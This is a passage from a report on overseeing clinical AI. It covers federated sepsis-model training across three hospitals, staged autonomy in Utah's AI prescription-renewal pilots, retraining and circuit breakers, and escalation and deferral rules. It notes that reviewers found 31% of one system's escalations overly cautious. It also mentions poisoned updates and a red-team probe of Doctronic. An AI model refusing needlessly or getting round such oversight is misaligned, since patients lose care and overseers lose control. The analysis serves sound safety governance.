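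*SLVR* (2025) says the privacy guarantee prevents the coordinator from checking an update before combining it with the rest. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) adds that secure aggregation alone doesn't stop poisoning (deliberately corrupted updates) or guarantee the privacy of the finished model.

Accidental faults are probably more common in hospitals than deliberate attacks. McWeeney (2026), in *A Pragmatic Framework for Federated Learning Risk and Governance*, considers a malicious insider at an academic medical centre unlikely and worries more about federations with outside partners. But secure aggregation hides a broken data feed just as well as it hides an attack.

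The coordinator might try to find the fault by repeating the round without C. If A and B send the same updates as before, the new total is 4,200. Subtracting it from 3,700 gives C's update, −500, which the protocol was supposed to hide.

*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) treats this as a general tension in which stronger privacy leaves less to inspect. It mentions group testing as one possible solution, in which the coordinator examines combined updates from groups of participants to work out which participant is bad. This needs a large federation, because with only three hospitals, the totals for A and B (4,200), A and C (2,500) and B and C (700) are enough to calculate each hospital's contribution.

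Cryptography can help a little. Some schemes let a hospital prove that its update meets a simple condition, such as a size limit, without revealing the update. But any limit that allowed A's coefficient of 0.50 would also allow C's faulty −0.50. *SLVR* therefore proposes testing updates on the other hospitals' private data, without revealing the updates or the data. This could catch the faulty coefficient, but it might also reject an honest update from C just because C's patients differ from those at A and B.

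Hospitals can also protect records by limiting how much any one record can affect the model and adding random noise, a technique called differential privacy. According to *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems*, this can reduce accuracy, especially for small participants. C would again be the most likely to lose accuracy.

### Testing the model at each hospital

A reviewer can learn how version 2 performs on hospital C's patients without seeing C's update. C can run version 2 on records it kept out of training and report that the model detected 65 of 100 septic patients. Gorkhali and Shrestha recommend this kind of site-level validation for every training round, because a stable average can hide a decline at a rural hospital or among elderly patients.

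Such a test shows where the model fails but not why. C's loss could come from faulty records at C, or from the weight of good records at A and B. Nobody can inspect all the training data, a problem Hatherley and colleagues call "federation opacity". They argue that it may be impossible to identify a hospital that contributed poor data, or to hold it responsible when patients are harmed.

A local test also contains any errors in the hospital's own data. If C's software mixes up two units for lactate, the error is in both the training and test records, and version 2 may pass at C for the wrong reason. Someone at C should compare a sample of the test records with the original charts.

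#### Starting with a few hospitals

In a staged rollout, a few pilot hospitals install the new version first, and the choice of hospitals strongly affects what the pilot can show. A pilot at Hospital A would only confirm that version 2 works well there, even though A is the obvious candidate because it has the most patients and probably the most technical staff.

A short pilot at C would not reveal the difference in detection either. C sees only about 12 septic patients in three months, of whom version 1 would detect nine and version 2 eight. A short pilot is better at revealing problems that affect every patient, such as a missing laboratory feed or a sudden doubling of alerts.

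C could instead run version 2 in the background for a year, without showing its alerts, while doctors kept using version 1. Both versions would score the same patients, and no patient's care would depend on the untested one. But C would wait a year for an update that might have helped.

#### Pausing a hospital

Gorkhali and Shrestha propose checks before each round. The coordinator would pause a hospital that repeatedly fails validation or sends abnormal updates, and let it rejoin once someone has found and fixed the fault. This is hard to combine with their advice to use secure aggregation as a baseline, because the coordinator then can't see which updates are abnormal. The hospital's own software would have to check each update before sending it, or the coordinator would have to rely on validation results.

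Pausing C also changes the model used for C's patients. With only A and B in the average, the shared lactate coefficient is 4,200 / 9,000 = 0.47, even further from C's own 0.10 than before. The coordinator should therefore decide separately whether C may contribute to training and whether its doctors should keep using the shared model.

### Permission to join a round

A hospital also needs legal and ethical permission to train on its patients' records, even if the records never leave the hospital. Ethics approvals and data-sharing agreements usually cover one study and expire on a set date. If hospital C's approval runs out on 31 March and training continues into April, its computer may keep contributing because nobody has stopped it. Zhang and colleagues warn that this could make the whole study non-compliant and invalidate its results.

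Their platform, FLA³, checks permission automatically. It lets a hospital take part only if three conditions all hold:

1. The study exists and its approval has not expired.
2. The hospital is a member of that study and its membership has not expired.
3. The hospital's role allows what it is asking to do.

A participant may train and test the model, but an observer may only test it. The observer role would suit a hospital that uses the shared model but doesn't train it, because the hospital could still test a new version on its own patients.

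FLA³ checks these conditions when a hospital registers, when it joins a study and before each round's updates are combined. In the example, it would refuse C from 31 March while A and B continued. It also refuses a hospital if any information is missing, such as an expiry date, so that a clerical omission can't result in approval. However, this means C might miss several rounds because someone left a field blank.

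The team tested the rules with 47 cases, 19 of them security and robustness tests that included incomplete or malformed requests. FLA³ gave the expected answer every time. But the team wrote both the rules and the tests, so the tests would not reveal whether the team had misread the law when writing a rule. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that writing rules manually can introduce errors.

They have installed the platform at five institutions in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, India and The Gambia. Full training across these institutions still needs approvals, and the iron deficiency results came from the simulation. *Admission Mechanisms for Scalable Federated Health Data Collaboration*, a 2026 proof of concept, takes a similar approach and ties each admission to a single session.

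A hospital with every approval in order can still send a bad update, such as a coefficient of −0.50, and Zhang and colleagues say that catching it requires other defences. Expiry stops only later updates, so the shared model keeps whatever it learned from C before 31 March. If C's approval turned out to have been invalid from the start, the coordinator might have to go back to a version from before C joined.

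The refusal should apply to training alone. If C's research approval lapses, its doctors should not lose their sepsis alerts the same night.

Few projects have worked out such rules in detail. In an earlier review by Zhang and colleagues, 87 of 89 federated methods for healthcare had no way to verify which computers were taking part. The same team reports that a 2025 review by Eden and colleagues, *A scoping review of the governance of federated learning in healthcare*, found that only 7 of its 39 papers examined governance mechanisms and none gave guidance on putting them into practice. *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics* reports that 16 of 38 studies discussed governance, but with little practical detail.

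### Who is responsible for the shared model

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, the manufacturer has to answer to the regulator for version 2. The manufacturer is generally whoever makes a device, or has it made, and markets it under their own name. If a company sells the sepsis model, the company is the manufacturer even though three hospitals trained the model. If a university coordinates the training and distributes the model under its own name, the university probably becomes the manufacturer, perhaps without having planned to.

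Contributing updates probably doesn't make a hospital a manufacturer. A hospital that retrains its own copy of the model and uses the result on patients comes much closer to being one, because it then decides what the device does.

EU law sets lighter regulatory requirements for devices that a hospital makes for its own use. *Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital "In-House" Medical Device Development and Implementation* (2026) proposes a process for developing such AI with clinicians, managers, regulatory specialists and employee representatives. But the lighter requirements do not apply to devices that a hospital transfers to another legal entity, so they may not cover a model shared by separately owned hospitals. Those hospitals would need legal advice before the first training round.

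McWeeney's framework, based on experience with a US National Cancer Institute network, gives the clearest division of roles. One "prime site" sets up the network and is responsible for the model. A committee with representatives from the sites approves the federated set-up and oversees the modelling, while each hospital's security and privacy officers protect its data. For high-risk projects, reviewers assess the training process before training starts, including whether it works consistently across the hospitals' data, and then assess the final model before anyone uses it.

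The framework is a guide that nobody has validated. Two of its authors work for NVIDIA, whose software it uses as the example. A committee would still have to choose between the four voting rules. McWeeney suggests the site with the most mature AI governance could lead the evaluation for a consortium. That makes sense given its expertise, but in the running example the site would probably be A, which has the most to gain from version 2.

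#### What each hospital owes

A hospital that trains the model owes the other hospitals good data. It should label sepsis as agreed, keep its approvals valid and tell the others about changes they can't see, such as a new lactate analyser. Hatherley and colleagues point out that clinicians will often have to prepare the training data, because the hospital can't send records to outside contractors. A doctor who spends two hours a week labelling data will need a colleague to see her patients during that time.

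It also has obligations to those patients. Hatherley and colleagues argue that keeping records inside the hospital doesn't settle whether patients must consent, because patients can object to what their data is used for, as well as to its being shared. They also note that many patients accept less control over their data when research brings a public benefit.

A hospital that uses the model has different duties. It should support the doctors who review the alerts, test each version on its own patients as far as their numbers allow, and report failures. Most hospitals in a federation would have both sets of duties, so a hospital that helps train the model should still test it.

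#### What the agreement should fix

*Federated learning in cancer imaging* recommends that institutions define who controls network access, starts training, approves updates and responds to problems, and that they keep training logs. For the three hospitals, an agreement should also answer some questions that are easy to forget:

- Which approval rule applies, and what happens when a hospital's test is inconclusive?
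- How long may a hospital keep an old version, and who supports it?
- Who may pause a hospital, and what must it do to rejoin?
- May the prime site send new training code to the others directly? McWeeney expects disputes here, because the prime site needs to make changes and the other hospitals may see its code as a threat to their systems.
- Who pays? Hatherley and colleagues mention the concern that hospitals could pay twice, once by contributing data and again to use the model.
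- What happens when a hospital leaves? Its computer can stop at once, but its past updates stay in the average, and the coordinator may have to retrain the model to remove them.

People who have built such networks think these questions are the hard part. *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth*, a commentary on a three-year project with nine institutions in five Nordic and Baltic countries, concludes that success depended far more on governance and trust than on sophisticated algorithms. This is one project's experience, but it is consistent with that of the Cambridge-led platform, where the software works at five sites but training is still awaiting permission.

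### Federated models in actual use

Pitsik, Shishkin and colleagues (2026), in *Federated learning in healthcare*, reviewed 772 studies and found that only 25 (3.2%) involved real deployments of federated learning rather than simulations. The models in those 25 studies generally performed almost as well as models trained on pooled data. The 3.2% figure doesn't show how many of the models are used by doctors in routine care.

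The published examples mostly concern training. *Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer* describes eight German university hospitals that trained models for heart CT scans, running 20 rounds for each model. *Nationwide federated learning for histopathology* reports a network across Germany that analyses tissue images on clinical infrastructure. The multiple sclerosis project is presented as a proof of concept. *Interpretable machine learning models for predicting perioperative myocardial injury in non-cardiac surgery* presents a federated design for three sites and leaves routine use for the future.

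The case closest to routine use is a model that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays. *Enhancing Privacy-Preserving Learning for Biomedical Applications with Large-Scale Distributed Data* reports that the model's developers deployed it at three sites in collaboration with Indiana University, Emory University and M Health Fairview. The paper doesn't say how doctors used the model or whether anyone retrained it.

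None of these sources gives the number of federated models in routine clinical use, and none describes one that hospitals retrain on a schedule. Such models may exist, because a company or hospital can retrain a model without publishing anything about it.

There is also little research to support scheduled retraining. *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction* reviewed 22 studies, of which nine used real data from several sites and only one reported testing its model across time periods. Without such tests, hospitals can't tell how quickly a shared model's performance declines or how often they would face a decision like the one about version 2.

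## When a system may be given more autonomy, and what retraining does to that permission

A hospital that has used a model for a year without serious trouble may want doctors to stop approving every output. Staged autonomy grants this in steps. The software starts under full review, and people reduce the review as evidence of safe performance builds up. The case for it has three premises:

1. People can measure how well the software performs while they supervise it.
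2. That measurement predicts how well it will perform with less supervision.
3. The measurement still applies after somebody updates the software.

If all three hold, good results under review justify less review, and the permission survives retraining.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

The best-documented real scheme is in Utah, where, according to TechTarget, the company Doctronic began using AI to renew prescriptions in January 2026. A patient photographs the label of a current medicine. The software checks the patient's identity and pharmacy records, asks about side effects, other drugs and recent illness, and then either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

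The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026) sets out three stages. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each prescription renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the software sends renewals itself and doctors review every decision afterwards. After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The state had limited evidence before the launch, as Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) noted. Doctronic's proposal included a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the software's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. But treating a new complaint is a different task from renewing a long-term drug.

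Utah has since tightened the terms. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines must now reach 250 renewals and receive the office's approval before it can advance. The original list had 191 drugs, so 250 renewals across the whole list would have averaged little more than one per drug. The list also included both vitamin D and the blood thinner apixaban, and a clean record on vitamins is almost no evidence of safety with blood thinners. The state removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. The first term ran to October 2026, and any continuation requires a new decision by the office.

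Two other Utah pilots use the same kind of staging. Legion Health's software renews psychiatric medicines. The company's doctors must agree with more than 98% of the software's first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Nolla Health's software diagnoses acne and prescribes creams and gels. Doctors review prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients and after the fact, each week, for the next 400. They then review at least 10% each month.

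### What a clean record can show

Suppose doctors review n independent cases and find no serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls below 5% once p exceeds roughly

p = 3/n

By the rule of three, a record of 300 cases without a serious error shows, with 95% confidence, that the serious error rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 3,000 such cases. The difference matters in a large programme, because software with a 1% rate would make about 100 serious errors in 10,000 renewals. A single serious error among the 300 cases would raise the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

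The rule counts only errors that reviewers recognise. If they catch 40% of errors, they find them at a rate of 0.4 × p, and the limit becomes 3/(0.4 × n). A clean record in 300 cases then shows only that the error rate is below 2.5%. The hospital would need 750 clean cases to bring the limit back to 1%, and 7,500 to reach 0.1%.

| Pilot | Cases reviewed in advance | Upper limit if no serious error appears | Same limit if reviewers catch 40% |
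|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 per group of medicines | 1.2% | 3% |
| Legion | 250 | 1.2% | 3% |
| Nolla | 100 | 3% | 7.5% |

Nolla's looser limit is defensible, because a wrong acne cream usually causes redness or dryness. For a blood thinner, 3% would be alarming.

The cases also need to be independent. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that many patients come back for a second or third prescription. The original agreement counts patients, but the state's later description counts prescriptions. If the software overlooks a woman's kidney disease, it may repeat the mistake in all her renewals, so 250 prescriptions from 100 people are weaker evidence than 250 prescriptions from 250 people.

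#### Agreement is not accuracy

Legion's pass mark of more than 98% allows at most four disagreements in 250 cases. This is better than Doctronic's original agreement, which named the agreement rate as a benchmark but set no pass mark. But software could still pass Legion's test by chance. If doctors would disagree with it 3% of the time in the long run, it would pass in about one attempt in eight.

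A worse problem is that poor review raises the agreement rate. Suppose the software is wrong in 5% of cases, and doctors catch 40% of those errors and accept everything else. They disagree with 2% of the decisions, so agreement is 98%, right at the limit. If they caught every error, agreement would be 95% and the software would not advance.

Results from Doctronic's first five months show that the agreement rate depends heavily on how a company counts it. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When they disagreed, a second doctor reviewed the case, and counting every renewal that at least one doctor found appropriate raised the rate to 97%. The second review could only raise the rate, because it covered only cases the first doctor had questioned. Both agreement rates would fall short of Legion's pass mark, though the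 two pilots may define agreement differently.

These doctors also judged each renewal on the information that the software had gathered, so they might have had no way to know if it had failed to ask about a new symptom. They worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. In March, Stanford Law School noted that there were no plans for an independent evaluation. The state has since begun an independent review, according to Fierce Healthcare.

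A hospital could measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting recommendations it knows are wrong, provided someone removes them before they reach the pharmacy. If doctors stopped 16 of 20, the catch rate would be 80%, and finding no errors in 300 cases would show an error rate below 1.25%. Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate of the catch rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 94%. Doctors could also record their own decision before seeing the software's, which would make agreement more informative.

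### What changes when doctors step back

Under full review, patients receive the combined work of the software and the doctor. In the earlier example, 300 errors reached patients with review, and 500 would have without it. To predict how the software would perform unsupervised, a hospital therefore has to count the errors that doctors corrected as well as those that reached patients.

About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the state's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in cases where its software and doctors disagreed as minor to moderate at worst. That is encouraging, but a licensed practitioner had authorised every prescription, so the absence of incidents is weak evidence of what the software would do alone.

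In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot, worried that the software would authorise renewals without enough clinical oversight. The state replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that doctors were still reviewing every renewal. This answers the worry only for the first stage, because the software gains the power to authorise renewals in the second.

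People may also behave differently once the software acts alone. Repeat patients could learn which answers lead to a renewal. An outside team that tried to misuse Doctronic's software found potential weaknesses, although the state judged that safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. Pharmacists can still send a renewal back to a doctor, but they might check less carefully after months without problems.

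If doctors check less as they get used to the software, this can distort the evidence even before anyone reduces the review. Suppose they catch 60% of errors in the first month and 30% in the sixth. If the software makes as many errors as before, the number of corrections halves, and a company could present the drop as progress.

Doctronic's second stage directly tests whether supervised results predict unsupervised ones, because the software sends renewals itself and doctors then check all of them. Finding no serious errors in 1,000 cases would put the rate of such errors below 0.3%. Fierce Healthcare reports instead that the company samples 10% of cases at this stage. If doctors checked 100 of the 1,000, finding no serious errors would only put the rate below 3%.

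If a doctor reviews prescriptions only afterwards, a wrong one may reach the patient before the doctor sees it. With weekly review, as in the Nolla pilot, the delay can be seven days. The permitted delay should depend on the drug, because a week may be acceptable for an acne cream, but a week on the wrong dose of a blood thinner could cause a serious bleed.

### What an update does to the permission

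Reviewing doctors thought that 31% of Doctronic's clinical escalations were overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, another co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. This might help patients who now wait unnecessarily for a doctor. But the extra approvals would be for patients the earlier version had refused to approve, and a record of its approved renewals includes none of them.

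Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the agreement, includes regular updates and using clinical outcomes in training. The agreement doesn't require the count of reviewed cases to restart after an update.

Suppose hospitals A, B and C share software that handles 3,000 routine renewals a year, and the manufacturer retrains it every January. Doctors reviewed 3,000 of version 1's renewals, at ten minutes each, and found no serious error. The hospitals then let it send renewals without approval. When version 2 arrives, they have three options:

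| Policy | Doctors' work before version 2 acts alone | What a clean result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the count | 3,000 renewals, or 500 hours over a year | Version 2's serious error rate is below 0.1% |
| Keep the autonomy level | None | Nothing about version 2 |
| Keep the level if a comparison of old and new outputs goes well | Only the cases where the outputs differ, perhaps 60, or 10 hours | Version 2 does as well as version 1 on the stored cases |

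Restarting the count is safest for patients, but version 2 would get permission to act alone just as version 3 replaced it, so no version would do so for long. The policy also discourages repairs, because a manufacturer that fixed a small fault would lose a year of autonomy. The hospitals could instead require only 300 clean cases, which would take about five weeks, but then they could rule out only a rate above 1%.

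Keeping the same autonomy level after retraining has no downside at first. But if version 2 makes serious errors in 1% of renewals, 30 patients a year receive a dangerous prescription. Doctors who check 10% of renewals would see about three of those 30 prescriptions and, if they catch 40% of the errors they see, would recognise about one.

To compare the two versions, the manufacturer runs version 2 on version 1's 3,000 stored cases. The doctors' earlier judgment still applies where both versions give the same output, so they need to review only the 60 cases where the outputs differ. If version 2 made serious errors in three of those, the upper limit on its serious error rate rises to about 0.26%, and the hospitals should probably restore full review.

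This saves a lot of work, but the manufacturer must keep the stored cases out of training, and the cases must still resemble current patients. Any error that doctors missed the first time stays hidden if version 2 repeats it. At a catch rate of 40%, even a perfect comparison leaves the limit at 0.25%.

When software talks to patients, the stored cases contain only answers to version 1's questions. If version 2 would have asked about dizziness and version 1 didn't, the record has no answer, and nobody can tell what version 2 would have decided. The comparison then covers only the final decision, so version 2's questioning must be tested on new patients, under review.

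For most updates, the comparison seems the best of the three policies if the hospitals add a short transition. During it, both versions would assess each new renewal, and a doctor would approve those on which they disagreed. If they disagreed as often as on the stored cases, the doctor would handle about five of 250 renewals a month. The hospitals should restart the count if the update changes the task, for example by adding a drug, or if the two versions' outputs differ in more than a small share of cases, say 5%.

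### Whether a change control plan could include the steps

A manufacturer might want its predetermined change control plan to cover staged reductions in clinician confirmation as well as retraining, although in the United States, removing the clinician would probably change the intended use and require a new submission. The plan could, for example, let clinicians stop confirming renewals after 3,000 clean cases. Fixing that number in advance would stop the manufacturer from lowering it later.

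The question is still open in Britain, but the MHRA advises that a plan's thresholds be both clinically meaningful and statistically detectable. For example, a limit of 0.1% serious errors might make clinical sense, but a test on 300 cases could not show that the software met it.

A plan that covered both kinds of change would also have to specify which version the count belongs to. Otherwise, a manufacturer could collect 2,900 clean cases with version 1, retrain the model, add 100 cases with version 2 and claim 3,000. The plan should either restart the count at zero after retraining or require a comparison of the two versions to justify counting the earlier cases.

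### Withdrawing autonomy automatically

Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, propose three levels of authority. At the first, software only monitors and raises alerts. At the second, it makes recommendations that people review. At the third, it takes a limited direct part in defined tasks under continued supervision. They object to treating autonomy as the natural next step after good test results, and compare clinical AI to a measuring instrument that needs calibration before use. By that analogy, a retrained model needs recalibration, as an instrument does after repair.

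The proposed requirement for the highest autonomy level is "convincing confirmation of safe and stable behavior". A hospital would still have to decide how many cases are enough, and choosing 300 rather than 3,000 would greatly affect the strength of the evidence.

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on how to withdraw autonomy. It is a proposal from Duke University, and its co-authors include the former FDA commissioner Robert Califf. ClinGuard supervises AI agents that coordinate care, for instance by finding a nursing-facility place for a patient who is leaving hospital. A separate layer of fixed rules checks each action the agent proposes and can approve it, return it for revision, block it or pass it to a person. High-risk clinical orders remain drafts until a clinician signs them.

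The agent earns autonomy separately for each type of task, and a circuit breaker lowers it automatically when monitoring detects a problem. Limits can vary with the task, the risk and the hospital unit, and each set has its own version number. Such narrow permissions would suit a shared model. If hospital C supplied only 300 of the 3,000 clean renewals, its own record could only establish a rate below 1%, rather than below 0.1%, so C might reasonably keep full review longer than A.

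Under ClinGuard, updates must pass tests against earlier behaviour and a trial in the background before release. The checking layer stays the same when a hospital replaces the agent, which preserves some protection but doesn't transfer the old agent's record to the new one. Fixed rules can stop an action that lacks a source or breaks a policy, but they may let through a plausible misjudgment that no rule covers.

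A circuit breaker also needs a trigger. Suppose the renewal software loses its permission after one or two serious errors in 300 reviewed cases:

| True rate of serious errors | Chance of demotion after one error | Chance of demotion after two errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 26% | 4% |
| 1% | 95% | 80% |
| 1%, with reviewers catching 40% | 70% | 34% |

If the hospitals regard 0.1% as acceptable, the one-error rule often demotes good software. The two-error rule rarely does, but when reviewers are weak, it fails to demote bad software about two times in three.

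Either rule may also be slow. At 250 renewals a month and a 10% sample, doctors review 25 cases a month and need a year to reach 300. Tracking the share of requests that the software approves would give a faster warning. A rise from 72% to 80% after an update would stand out within a month, because chance alone would rarely produce so large a jump in 250 requests. The rise would not prove that the extra approvals were wrong, but it would be a good reason to restore advance review while someone investigated.

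When a system loses autonomy, its work returns to doctors at once. Reviewing 250 renewals a month at ten minutes each takes about 42 hours, and if the hospital has reassigned those hours, doctors will rush approvals instead of checking them properly. A system should regain autonomy more slowly than it loses it. When clinicians override ClinGuard too often, for example, developers adjust the limit in the background, and clinicians review the result before it takes effect.

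Utah's is the only one of these schemes with published results from real patients, mainly agreement rates and incident reports. At three months, the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. Wu and colleagues demonstrated ClinGuard on stored hospital records and do not claim that it improves safety or reduces workload. The three-level framework is also a proposal.

Utah could learn more by keeping advance review for a randomly chosen half of the 1,000 patients in Doctronic's second stage. Doctors could then compare patients' outcomes with and without advance review, though with 500 patients in each half they could detect only a large difference in serious harm.

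## Escalation: who is told, how fast, and what happens if nobody answers

Withdrawing a system's autonomy at three in the morning protects patients only if somebody takes over its work. An escalation path is the rule that says which event goes to whom, how fast, and what happens if nobody answers. It has five elements. For a sepsis alert at night, they might be:

- Trigger: the patient's risk score passes the threshold.
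- Recipient: the doctor on call for that ward.
- Deadline: she responds within 15 minutes.
- Authority: she may order cultures and antibiotics without asking anyone.
- Default: if she hasn't responded after 15 minutes, the software pages the senior doctor.

An escalation path fails if it lacks a clear trigger, a named recipient, a deadline, a recipient with the authority to act, or a default for when nobody answers. With a vague trigger, such as "call if the patient looks worse", the nurse may wait for another reading. Without a named recipient, the alert appears on a screen that three people can see, and each may assume that another is dealing with it. Without a deadline, the doctor finishes an admission first and arrives two hours later. If the alert goes to a nurse who can't order antibiotics, the patient's treatment doesn't change, even if the alert arrives on time. Without a default,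 the patient depends on one doctor, who may be resuscitating somebody else.

Alerts can also fail to reach the doctor. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two reports to the FDA about the WAVE Clinical Platform, which lets staff view patients' monitors remotely. In both, the system failed to send emergency alerts to the intended recipients, though no patient was severely harmed. The default should therefore depend on whether the doctor has acknowledged the alert, not on whether the software has sent it. The second page should also use a different channel, since the first channel may be broken.

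Suppose the doctor on call answers 90% of 3,000 alerts in time. The other 300 go to a senior doctor who also answers 90% in time, which leaves 30 without a timely answer. The real number would probably be higher, because one emergency can occupy both doctors.

The default when nobody answers also affects the autonomy level. If the software orders antibiotics itself after 15 minutes without a reply, it has permission to treat patients without a clinician's approval, most likely on nights when the ward is busiest. If the reviewer at an approval gate doesn't answer, the safe default is to keep the new version out of use.

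Paging a doctor for every alert can do harm. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to reduce diagnostic errors in emergency medicine* warns that interruptions, including AI alerts, fragment doctors' work and lead to errors. It cites the "five rights" of decision support: the right information, person, format, channel and time. A pager suits an alert with a 15-minute deadline, while a message about a slow rise in false alerts can wait until morning.

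Written escalation policies often omit something, such as a deadline. In *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026) describe a system they built to write medication instructions for patients after a consultation. If an instruction contradicts the recorded dose, for example, a reviewer must approve or correct it before release. The policy therefore establishes what triggers a review, who handles it and what they can do, and the patient gets no instruction if nobody responds. But it sets no deadline for the reviewer, so a patient might go home without the instruction. The team has not yet tested the system with users.

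### Passing doubtful cases to a clinician

Software defers when it leaves a case to a clinician instead of answering it. The simplest rule compares the likely costs:

defer if p > q + c

Here p is the chance that the software is wrong about this patient, q is the chance that the clinician would be wrong, and c is the harm from taking up her time, as a fraction of the harm from one error. If q is 0.08 and c is 0.02, the software defers a case when p is 0.15 and answers when p is 0.05.

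Developers can set this rule by hand, using the model's estimate of its uncertainty. They can also train a model to learn the rule from past cases that include the software's answer, the clinician's answer and the correct one. They usually train either a second model that routes each case or a single model with "defer" as an extra answer. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) compared learned rules with uncertainty estimates on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of data, and found the estimates promising.

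That result matters for a model that hospitals retrain, because a learned deferral rule reflects one version of the software and one group of clinicians. If version 2 corrects the false alarms for dialysis patients, a rule learned from version 1 will still send those patients to doctors. The manufacturer should therefore retest the rule with every release.

#### What deferral achieves on test images

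*Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis* (2019) describes an early example of escalation. An algorithm diagnosed or ruled out pneumonia with confidence in over half of the test cases and passed the rest to a group of radiologists. The combination was more accurate than either alone, but a group of radiologists is rarely available on a night shift.

CoDoC (2023), which drew wider attention to the idea, uses an existing AI tool's confidence scores to decide whether to rely on the tool or a clinician. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* takes a similar approach to liver scarring. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis and the model was better at early scarring. Combining them reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%.

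*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested learned deferral on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI help. Earlier work had mostly simulated the human readings. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, the radiologists alone 91.9%, and the radiologists with AI help 92.3%. A rule that chose between the AI and an unaided radiologist was no more accurate than the AI alone, at 92.0%. When the rule could also choose a radiologist with AI help, accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38% of cases going to a radiologist.

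A rule based only on which finding was in question, such as an enlarged heart, also reached 97.5%, so this result is weaker support for deferral than it looks. Such a rule is a fixed list of who reads which finding. It can improve accuracy, but it can't pick out the unusual patient whom a doctor ought to see. Sun and colleagues also pooled the radiologists' answers, so a single radiologist might do worse. Ordinary deferral did better on two larger collections, at about 95%, but there the team had simulated both the AI's answers and the effect of its help.

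Disagreement between readers could also trigger escalation. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* paired an AI reader with a human reader for photographs of the retina and used arbitration to settle their differences. This required much less human reading than using two human readers, and diagnostic performance was comparable in selected settings. It saves less work than letting the AI answer alone, but a person can still object when the AI is confidently wrong.

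All these studies compared readings with reference diagnoses, so they don't show whether patients do better when a deferral rule decides who sees a doctor.

#### What the clinician does with a deferred case

The formula treats q as fixed, but the message "the model has deferred" can change how often clinicians are wrong. Jabbour and colleagues attribute the undertreatment in their experiment to how clinicians responded to withheld predictions, not to errors in choosing which ones to withhold. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) concludes that deferral relocates errors rather than removing them. That is too strong as a general rule, because overall accuracy partly recovered in that experiment. Still, it is a good reason to test the message as well as the model. A message such as "No assessment available: examine the patient as usual" might work better than a blank score.

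*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) adds the option of asking for more information about the patient, which is sometimes more useful than involving a doctor. If the sepsis model is unsure because nobody has measured lactate, it could request the test and score the patient again. The paper also cites evidence that language models with high diagnostic performance don't necessarily abstain when they should, so a hospital has to test separately whether a model abstains appropriately.

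### Errors made with confidence

In *AI-Instigated Human Oversight*, Roy (2026) proposes that the AI itself start the escalation. She argues that oversight in most current systems depends on something outside the model, which leaves gaps. Her design has four layers. The first estimates the model's uncertainty, the second checks whether the output fits the clinical context and can be explained, the third checks for ethical problems, and the fourth keeps a human in command. The design is conceptual, and Roy leaves testing to future research.

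It works poorly when the model is confident but wrong. The septic patient on a beta-blocker, for example, gets a low score with no obvious sign that it is unreliable. The second layer might flag the drug on his medication list, but only if somebody had included that check.

The earlier model is wrong in 500 of 10,000 cases. Suppose it escalates 1,500 doubtful cases, which include 300 of the errors. Doctors have more time for each case, so they catch 60% of those errors instead of 40%. They correct 180 and miss 120, and the other 200 errors reach patients without review. In total, 320 errors reach patients, compared with 300 if doctors had reviewed every case and caught 40% of the errors. Many hospitals would accept 20 more errors if doctors had to review only 15% of the cases.

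But if 350 of the 500 errors are confident, 410 reach patients. Retraining can increase the share of errors that are confident without changing overall accuracy, and the number of escalations may even fall. Doctors should therefore also check a random sample of the cases that the model doesn't escalate. In the first example, a 5% sample would contain 425 cases and about ten errors. Checking them would protect few patients directly, but it could reveal that confident errors were becoming more common.

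### From one hospital to the others

A doctor can correct the advice about her own patient, but a fault in version 2 also affects patients she will never see. The hospital then has three things to ask for: a pause of the alerts or the training, a rollback to an earlier approved version, and notice to the other hospitals. The agreement between hospitals A, B and C might set out the path like this, with deadlines that are only suggestions:

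| Event | Recipient and deadline | Authority | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alerts suddenly double on a ward at C | C's clinical AI lead, 1 hour | Switch off the alerts at C | The senior nurse on duty switches them off |
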